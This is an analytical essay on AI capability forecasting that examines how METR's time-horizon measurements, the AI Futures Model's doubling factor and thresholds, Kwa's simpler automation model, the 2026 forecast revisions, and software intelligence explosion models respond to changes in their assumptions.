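A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Lognormal ranges in timeline models have the same weakness, since changing one end of the range can move the median.

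METR tried other success curves. One allowed a 0.5% failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some had thicker tails, and some assumed no particular shape. The reasonable ones changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

Excluding the 34 tasks METR has made public had a larger effect, cutting the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from four machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

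Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. The longest task lengths are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up near the top of the range. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

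The last column of this table converts each result into a delay, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months and that every AI model's horizon is off by the same factor. A factor of 1.5 is then log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 of a doubling, or 2.3 months.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Delay to any later crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | none |
| Alternative success curve | about 8 hours | 2.3 months |
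| Correction for task-length errors | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which comes from resampling the tasks, ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Those ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of growth.

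The conversion is too optimistic when an error affects only the newest AI models, because the error also changes the slope of the trend. Suppose the horizon seems to have doubled six times in two years, but the latest measurement is 1.5 times the true value and the earliest is correct. The true doubling time is then 4.4 months instead of 4, and a 125-year horizon that seemed 15.5 doublings away arrives about nine months later than expected. Several of METR's checks found errors of this kind, which affected Opus 4.6 substantially and older models little.

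### Four trends with the same past

A Bayesian reanalysis posted online in early 2026 replaced METR's two separate steps, a curve for each AI model and then a line through the horizons, with a single model. It used *item response theory*, which educational testers developed for exams:

P(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

θ is an AI model's ability, b is a task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's own curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the reanalysis, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time but also varies at random between tasks. This variation turned out to be very large. A task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

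The reanalysis then used four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear, quadratic, a power law, and a saturating curve, which levels off. If ability rises linearly, the horizon doubles at a constant pace. The quadratic and the fitted power law both bend upwards.

All four curves fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and each had a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.067. With METR's older data added, the scores differed by at most about 3 points.

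The curves gave very different dates for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success. With the saturating curve, the horizon almost never reached even one month. An equal mixture of the quadratic and the power law gave a mean date of April 2031. A rough extrapolation of the linear trend, at 131 days per doubling, gives about 2033.

If a forecaster weighted the four shapes equally because they fit equally well, the forecasted capability would never arrive in about a quarter of runs. The overall median date would then be the 67th percentile of the runs in which it does arrive. A quarter is probably too high, since the saturating curve was included without much argument, but the fit to past data gives no reason to lower it.

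### Two meanings of 80% success

The reanalysis also found that the 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The two definitions agree at 50% success.

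For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. The marginal figure may be too low, because the reanalysis counted errors in researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. A statistician working with METR handled the tasks with estimated times separately and got marginal horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones.

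Even a 26-fold gap is only 4.7 doublings. It moved the date of a 125-year horizon by about 1.7 years on the linear trend and by ten months, from June 2030 to April 2031, on the mixture of upward-bending curves.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an even more extreme example. It defines an AI model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or nearly 4 million years of work. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early 2026 to late 2026.

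### One curve infinite, the other at six months

titotal had made the same point about rival curves in 2025 with just two, fitted to METR's 11 data points from 2019 onwards. Each has three parameters. One is the accelerating curve from the AI 2027 model, with its parameters refitted to the data. The other is a quadratic in the logarithm of the horizon. With t in years from April 2025, they come to roughly:

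H = 9.5 minutes × (1 − t/4.6)^(−7.9)

H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

| | Refitted AI 2027 curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in April 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Horizon in April 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Horizon in April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Horizon at the start of 2030 | infinite | about 6 months of work |
| Date of a 1-month horizon | December 2027 | March 2029 |
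| Date of a 125-year horizon | February 2029 | mid-2032 |

The curves reach a 1-month horizon 15 months apart and a 125-year horizon 40 months apart. Most of the measurement errors described above shift the forecast date by two to five months. titotal concluded that 11 data points are too few to support a curve more complicated than an ordinary exponential.

Progress soon exceeded both curves. They give horizons of about 66 and 46 minutes for spring 2026, but Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Refitting either curve with a steeper slope would bring it closer to the new point, so this result doesn't show which shape is right.

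METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the plain exponential because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That rules out some simple alternatives, but it is weaker evidence against curves with an extra parameter, which can stay close to an exponential for years before they bend. METR also rejects a logistic trend, because small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings.

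### The slope and the results of late 2026

METR doesn't claim much precision for any single horizon. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on its limitations that the important numbers were the long-run slope and the 2030 date it implied for a 1-month horizon. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so misjudging the lengths of the tasks at one end by a factor of 2 changes the slope by only about 8%.

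ErnestScribbler's (2026) independent *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves varied more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lower them.

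Neither analysis can rule out an error that grows with task length. The doubling time could be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test this. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and it acknowledges in its note that misjudging how long the others take could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

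Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI whose ability improved steadily would seem to speed up through that range and slow down afterwards, so a forecaster could mistake an effect of the scale for a doubling factor below 1. METR has noted that changing this factor alone can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

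By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to one month in mid-2027, about three years earlier than METR originally extrapolated.

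The slope was robust to measurement errors, but it didn't stay constant. In February 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

METR's tasks are self-contained and usually have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also included work that needs more judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks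 of four to eight hours.

A logistic curve through each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. Both are far below 40 hours, but the horizon still doubles about every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, less than half a doubling in seven months. Each curve rests on only two points, so its estimates are uncertain, especially at lengths well below two hours. But Naam, using OpenAI's fuller data, also puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. On these tasks, choosing 80% success instead of 50% would change a forecast's slope as well as its starting point.

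## The AI Futures Model (2025–2026): one growth factor and a 130-year threshold

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model replaced the time-horizon model used for *AI 2027*. It still extends METR's trend with a doubling factor until the horizon is long enough to fully automate coding. But it treats that point as a compute requirement, like those in Cotra's and Davidson's models, and simulates how long developers will take to meet it. Two of its 33 parameters largely determine the requirement: the doubling factor d, with a median of 0.92, and the horizon an automated coder needs, which Eli Lifland put at about 130 years of human work.

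### From a horizon to a compute requirement

The calculation starts by estimating the effective compute behind each point on METR's chart, which turns a trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The model then extends this trend. With d at 0.92, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute than the one before.

Suppose the 80% horizon was half an hour at the start of 2026 and was doubling every 5.5 months, the forecasters' estimate at the time. A horizon of 130 years is then 19 doublings away. Each doubling requires a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last, so all 19 together require only as much compute growth as 9.9 doublings at the starting rate. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the 130-year horizon requires about 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the starting level. With d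 at 1, it requires 9.7 orders of magnitude more.

Next, the model fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve must match the forecaster's estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and reach 100% at the requirement. A higher d therefore delays the date by moving the requirement further away and by flattening the curve, which means AI gives researchers less help before they reach the requirement.

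The rest of the model simulates research. Automation adds coding labour, but with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the labour only about doubles its effect. Experiments also need computation, which limits how much extra coding can achieve, and each software improvement makes the next harder to find. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

AI Futures Project compared this model with the AI 2027 model by running both with Lifland's median parameters. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027, on the old model's accelerating curve, to December 2031. Smaller research speed-ups before full automation account for about two of those five years. Including the computation that experiments need accounts for another year, and slower growth in computation and staff accounts for one more. New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend, account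 for the remaining year. About three of the five years came from changes to the equations, which testing the old model's parameters could not have revealed.

### Why the threshold is so long

Daniel Kokotajlo initially set the threshold at 3 years, compared with Lifland's 130. Both numbers refer to an imaginary extension of METR's test suite, because nobody could time a person on a task that takes 130 years of consecutive work.

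The main reason for a long threshold is the gap between test tasks and real jobs. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. The tasks are also better defined than much real work and need less knowledge of an existing codebase. An AI could therefore succeed at year-long test tasks and still be unable to replace a company's programmers. In a follow-up study, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If horizons for a company's everyday coding were shorter by the same factor, a 130-year horizon on the tests would correspond to 1.3 to 3.3 years on the job.

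Reliability is another reason, because according to METR, some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The 98% horizon is about 65 times shorter than the 80% horizon on a logistic success curve as flat as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI with an 80% horizon of 130 years would then have a 98% horizon of about 2 years. This estimate is rough, since METR's data provide little information about the top of the curve.

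These arguments support a threshold well above the length of an ordinary project, but they don't support 130 years over 13 or 1,300. METR doubts that such long horizons have a clear meaning. A 3-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a 3-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one alone. No task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person. By August 2026, AI Futures Project had conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

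### The same change, very different dates

METR's range of 2028 to 2050 for the automated coder comes from changing d alone. Others have set d to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. With Kokotajlo's other settings, this delayed the date by five years, to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about 4 months, he got 2030. A forum commenter who set d to 1 on the model's website got 2042.

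A simplified calculation shows how one change can have such different effects. It starts from the same half-hour horizon and leaves out AI's help with research. In two of the rows, growth in effective compute slows to a third of its earlier pace in 2031.

| Threshold | First doubling | Growth from 2031 | Date if d = 0.92 | Date if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 months | unchanged | October 2028 | July 2030 |
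| 3 years | 5.5 months | unchanged | November 2029 | March 2032 |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | one third | November 2029 | August 2034 |
| 130 years | 5.5 months | unchanged | July 2030 | September 2034 |
| 130 years | 5.5 months | one third | July 2030 | February 2042 |

Raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays the date by less than two years in the top row and by more than eleven years in the bottom row. With a longer threshold, d affects more doublings, and a longer first doubling makes each of them slower. The slowdown has no effect when d is 0.92, because the horizon reaches the threshold before 2031. When d is 1 and the threshold is 130 years, eight doublings remain at the end of 2030, and each takes 16.5 months.

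The d = 1 column comes close to Kokotajlo's 2030 and 2034 and to the commenter's 2042. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out so much. A fall to one third is also steeper than the forecasters expect for computation itself. In METR's approximation of the model's inputs, computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, and gradually less after that. But slower growth in computation and staff also slows software progress, so several factors slow the growth of effective compute at once.

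Values of d above 1 push the date back much further. At d = 1.1, reaching a 130-year threshold takes 23 years even if effective compute growth never slows. The 90th percentile of Lifland's model output was 2062, and runs with d near or above 1 probably account for much of that tail.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other parameters fixed when he changed d. Someone who thinks the horizon grows exponentially has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and might also choose a different threshold. In the simplified calculation, a forecaster with d at 1 and a threshold of about three months gets the same date as one with d at 0.92 and a threshold of 130 years. Setting d to 1 while keeping the 130-year threshold combines one forecaster's view of the trend with another's view of the threshold, so the 2042 and 2050 dates may overstate how far apart people with consistent views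 are.

The model's website includes a sensitivity analysis that its builders call basic. The date of the automated coder is very sensitive to the threshold, the present doubling time and d. The time from there to superintelligence depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The builders made the five most influential parameters the website's main sliders, taking both periods into account, so a main slider can have little effect on the date of the automated coder.

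### Should d be below 1?

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which also underlies the AI 2027 model's accelerating curve, is that an AI that outperforms people at every task would have an unlimited horizon. An exponential curve never reaches an unlimited horizon, so the growth rate must rise at some stage. METR considers this a good argument.

The argument doesn't show when growth starts to speed up, though. A d of 0.99 also leads to an infinite horizon, but in the simplified calculation it brings the 130-year date forward by only nine months compared with exponential growth, while 0.92 brings it forward by more than four years. The argument also depends on how a horizon is defined, as AI Futures Project acknowledges, and METR defines it by an absolute success rate. If people fail at a third of projects that take decades, an AI slightly better than people at tasks of every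 length could still have a finite 80% horizon.

Supporters of a low d also argue that long tasks require many of the same skills. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require an AI to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. An AI that can already do this for a year may need to learn little more to do it for two. This is a reason to expect a d below 1 today, not just eventually. The opposite is also possible, since very long projects involve vague goals and feedback that takes months to arrive, and training tasks of that length will be expensive to create. Lifland partly allowed for this difficulty by choosing a higher d than he otherwise would have.

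METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, which could be an early sign of acceleration. Kokotajlo leaned against this reading in December 2025. Other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. Companies had also sharply increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from attempts at tasks, and they couldn't keep raising it so quickly once it made up most of their training computation. He still thought it plausible that the steeper trend was the upturn that should come a year or two before horizons become infinite.

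Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks. He argues that automatically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks, so forecasts that extend METR's trend overestimate the length of real tasks AI can handle by a large margin that grows every month. A few months of data from one company can't settle the value of d, but they suggest that it could be below 1 on test tasks and above 1 on messier work. The threshold would have to account for that difference.

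### Adjusting the output by hand

Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for a possible shortage of training data and unknown mistakes in the model. His experience with the AI 2027 model supported the allowance for mistakes. That model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had chosen 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

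His final distribution has a very long tail of late dates. The 10th percentile, mid-2027, is 5 years before the median, and the 90th percentile, 2085, is more than 50 years after it.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He intuitively expected earlier dates than the model did, but also allowed for later ones out of caution. Someone who saw only the two forecasters' medians might conclude that Kokotajlo had made no adjustments.

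### A simpler model without a doubling factor

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published the eight-parameter model that gives 99% automation of AI research in 2032. He built it in about 15 hours, partly because he disagreed with how strongly the AI Futures Model depends on d. His model links effective compute directly to automation, without a time horizon, which he thought would give much narrower ranges.

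Kwa also assumed that capability never grows faster than exponentially unless its inputs do, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks that aren't automated. Like keeping automation below 100%, both assumptions make the date later. One simplification makes it earlier, because enough computation can compensate for a labour shortage more fully than in the AI Futures Model.

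The date depends mainly on β (how quickly software improvements get harder) and 1/v (how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks). The other parameters matter little, even the relative importance of labour and computation. METR explains that both inputs grow quickly, labour through automation and computation through investment, so research speeds up regardless of which one matters more.

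The range for 1/v now has much of the influence on the forecast that d and the threshold had. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks at the start of 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. To reach 99% automation, effective compute would have to grow about 2,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and about 2 billion-fold if 1/v is 4.2. At the model's starting rate of 13-fold growth a year, that takes 3 years in the first case and 8.4 in the second, not counting any speed-up from AI.

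That range is much narrower than the two decades between METR's earliest and latest dates for different values of d, partly because Kwa drew each basic parameter from a triangular distribution, which has no tails. A 1/v of 6 would give almost 12 years by the same calculation, but no run uses that value. One of the AI Futures forecasters thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's output.

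Kwa also argued that early data on automation could rule out the latest dates. Suppose AI had automated 37.5% of coding by the start of 2026 but at most 20% a year earlier. If automation continues along a logistic curve at that pace, it reaches 95% about four years later, when the horizon is around 14 years. The curve would have to be much flatter for an automated coder to require a 130-year horizon and arrive in 2049. The AI Futures forecaster answered that nobody had good measurements of how much AI helped programmers, and that the logistic shape was a guess.

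The two models' medians were close, which METR took as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. In its note, METR also predicts that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The AI Futures Model with d = 1 is a counterexample if that value counts as reasonable, and METR's argument against such values relies on estimates of automation that were still rough.

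### What moved the forecasts in 2026

The forecasters published three updates in 2026. The last concerns a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | new model |
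| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | shorter doubling time, lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new ways to set the requirement |
| November 2026 (AI researcher) | 2027 | 2027 | estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress |

The April change came mostly from data. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, because METR's enlarged task suite showed a faster trend and new AI models had continued it. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from 3 years to 1, but this was a judgement about what horizons mean, made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

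The simplified calculation can separate the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. With d at 0.92, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 13 months, and the lower threshold by only another two. The total is close to the actual shift in his median. Lifland's smaller cut to the doubling time brings the date forward by 10 months in the same calculation, but his median moved by at least a year and a half. The difference may come from runs with a higher d, where shorter doubling times have a larger effect. With d at 1, his cut brings the date forward by 19 months.

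By August the forecasters were looking for an alternative to horizons. AI Futures Project listed the unclear threshold and the disagreement over acceleration as "huge weaknesses" of the method. The new version can set the compute requirement by using the horizon trend, by extending the "uplift" that AI gives programmers, or by extending the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level consistent with an automated coder. Each forecaster weights the three methods, putting most of the weight on uplift, and the model combines the results.

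The threshold for an automated coder is less uncertain when measured in uplift than in time horizon. The full model's median uplift threshold is 32, and using it instead of the 20 in Kokotajlo's simple version adds only about three and a half months to the forecast. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of 1 month or 100 years. With exponential growth and a 5.5-month doubling time, those two horizons would be reached almost five years apart.

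The doubling time of uplift is harder to estimate. In surveys, the typical Anthropic employee's estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new AI model raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Uplift would take 8 months to rise from 2 to 20 at the surveys' pace, 15 months at the corrected pace and 21 months at Kokotajlo's. Respondents also probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and the surveys covered different groups.

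Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three methods giving similar dates. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and all three share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. AI Futures Project says its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters but may have been unconsciously biased. It also says Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model's forecasts were too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

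The November revision followed a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

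They then kept the August parameter distributions and discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher among the remaining runs was February 2027. Those runs came from the fast tail of the original distribution, so a part of the model that had barely affected the old median now determined the new one. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median became later because the remaining runs accelerated more slowly.

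Filtering selects a model's best runs without correcting the equations that made the observation so surprising. Lifland and colleagues explored changes to the model's parameters and structure that might explain the miss, but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or in mid-2028. They combined all of these by judgement in their final forecasts. Lifland's own median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

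In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to one report after failing to respond to earlier evidence. METR's range for Anthropic's pace was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is about 1.24-fold, so the August model needed far less correction than the filtered runs imply.

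## Software intelligence explosion models: waiting times when returns are near the critical value

The models discussed so far estimate when AI will be able to do the work of programmers or researchers. Another group starts after AI has taken over AI research and estimates whether each doubling of software capability comes sooner than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a *software intelligence explosion* as a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress with no growth in computation or human researchers. The wait depends mainly on the returns parameter, r. When r may be close to 1, a modest change to its assumed range can move the median from two years to several decades, or leave no finite median.

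### Why r = 1 divides acceleration from slowdown

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) explains the parameter r, which measures the returns to research effort. If doubling research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. That doubling of researchers produces r further doublings of efficiency, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

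Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this equation:

A′ = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality, A′ is its rate of change, and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^ε, where:

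ε = λ − β = β(r − 1)

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, a ratio that works much like the doubling factor in a time-horizon model. Chan and colleagues' central estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, give an r of about 1.39 and an ε of 0.39, so each doubling takes 24% less time. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

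The evidence doesn't settle whether returns to research effort are above or below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with very large uncertainties. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields.

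Their other measure used the growth of OpenAI's computation, about 3.7-fold a year, and of its staff, about 2.3-fold. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year. Weighting computation by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives an r of about 0.96.

### Davidson and Houlden's bounded explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models progress after full automation, with a fixed amount of computation. They sampled three parameters evenly on a logarithmic scale:

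| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2 to 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit of software improvement | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates |

The returns fall as software approaches the limit, so every run eventually slows down. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

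With this range, r starts above 1 in about 58% of runs. The 60% figure depends on the size of the speed-up as well as on acceleration. If software normally accounts for half of AI progress, an eightfold speed-up in software (the middle of the speed-up range) produces four years' worth of AI progress in one year, even at a constant pace.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the limit. In slightly more than half of the runs, the limit is less than ten years' worth of progress away, so no value of r could produce that much. Davidson based the limit on interviews about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and called the estimates especially speculative. He later told a reader it was fair to say that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

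### Waits that lengthen as r approaches 1

A model without a limit behaves differently. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use Chan and colleagues' equation with a constant r, so software quality reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. If g is the current growth rate of software, the wait is:

T = 1/(εg)

This follows because g is proportional to A^ε and so grows at the rate εg. Therefore 1/g falls by ε per unit of time and reaches zero after a time 1/(εg).

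Li and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which makes g about 0.154 per month. With β at 1.01, the wait is about 6.43/(r − 1) months:

| r | Wait until software quality reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |
| 1 or less | never |

A forecaster who isn't sure whether r is above or below 1 will usually give some probability to values just above 1. The wait is longer than t only if ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). If the probability density of ε at zero is p, the chance of landing in that narrow strip is about p/(gt) for large t. A wait ten times as long is therefore only a tenth as likely. (Davidson's semi-informative priors can produce the same 1/t tail after a long record of failure.)

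The mean wait is infinite, even among the cases where r is above 1 and an explosion is certain. In the far tail, a wait of 100 to 200 years is twice as likely as one of 200 to 400 years, but half as long on average. Both ranges therefore add the same amount to the mean, and so does each of the infinitely many later ranges formed by doubling the endpoints.

For example, Li and colleagues use a lognormal prior for r with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, an estimate that Chan and colleagues quote. This prior gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits exceed 5 years and 7.4% exceed 10 years. By the 1/t rule, about 0.7% exceed a century.

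Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times, with r fixed at 1.39. This randomness has much less effect on the tail. If each improvement doubles software quality, 90% of explosions take between 9.7 and 31.9 months, and the probability of a much longer wait falls exponentially with its length. The critical value is still r = 1.

Li and colleagues caution that their figures validate the calculation under the chosen prior, but not the prior itself or the interval it is based on. They present the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Their model omits shortages of computation and data, and the size of a typical improvement has no direct counterpart in real data.

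### Moving the bottom of the range

The 17.3-month median leaves out the 26% of cases in which r is 1 or less. If those count as "never", the overall median is the 67th percentile of waiting times among the cases that do explode, or about 27 months. Because a higher r always means a shorter wait, this is also the wait at the median r, which for this prior is √(0.727 × 2.094) ≈ 1.234.

The next table changes only the bottom end of the 90% interval and fits a new lognormal each time.

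| Bottom end | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Median wait if r exceeds 1 | Percentile of those cases that becomes the overall median | Overall median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 15 months | 56th | 17 months |
| 0.727 | 74% | 17 months | 67th | 27 months |
| 0.6 | 62% | 18 months | 81st | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 52% | 18 months | 96th | 23 years |
| 0.48 | 50.2% | 18 months | 99.5th | about 210 years |
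| 0.45 | 47% | 18 months | none | no finite median |

The overall median becomes infinite when the lower end of the range for r falls to about 0.478, because the product of the two ends is then 1 and the median of r is exactly 1. But the median among cases that explode barely changes, so a forecaster who publishes only that median would see almost no effect.

The top end of the range matters much less than the bottom end. Lowering the bottom end from 0.727 to 0.5 adds about 21 years to the overall median, while raising the top end by a similar factor, from 2.094 to 3, shortens it by only 14 months.

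Much of this sensitivity comes from the lognormal, because lowering its bottom end to 0.5 also lowers the median r from 1.23 to 1.02. Stretching only the lower half of the distribution would keep the median r at 1.23 and the overall median at 27 months. The chance of an explosion would fall to 65%. The median among exploding cases would also fall, from 17 months to 15, even though the forecast is more pessimistic, because the stretched distribution has less probability just above 1, where explosions are slowest.

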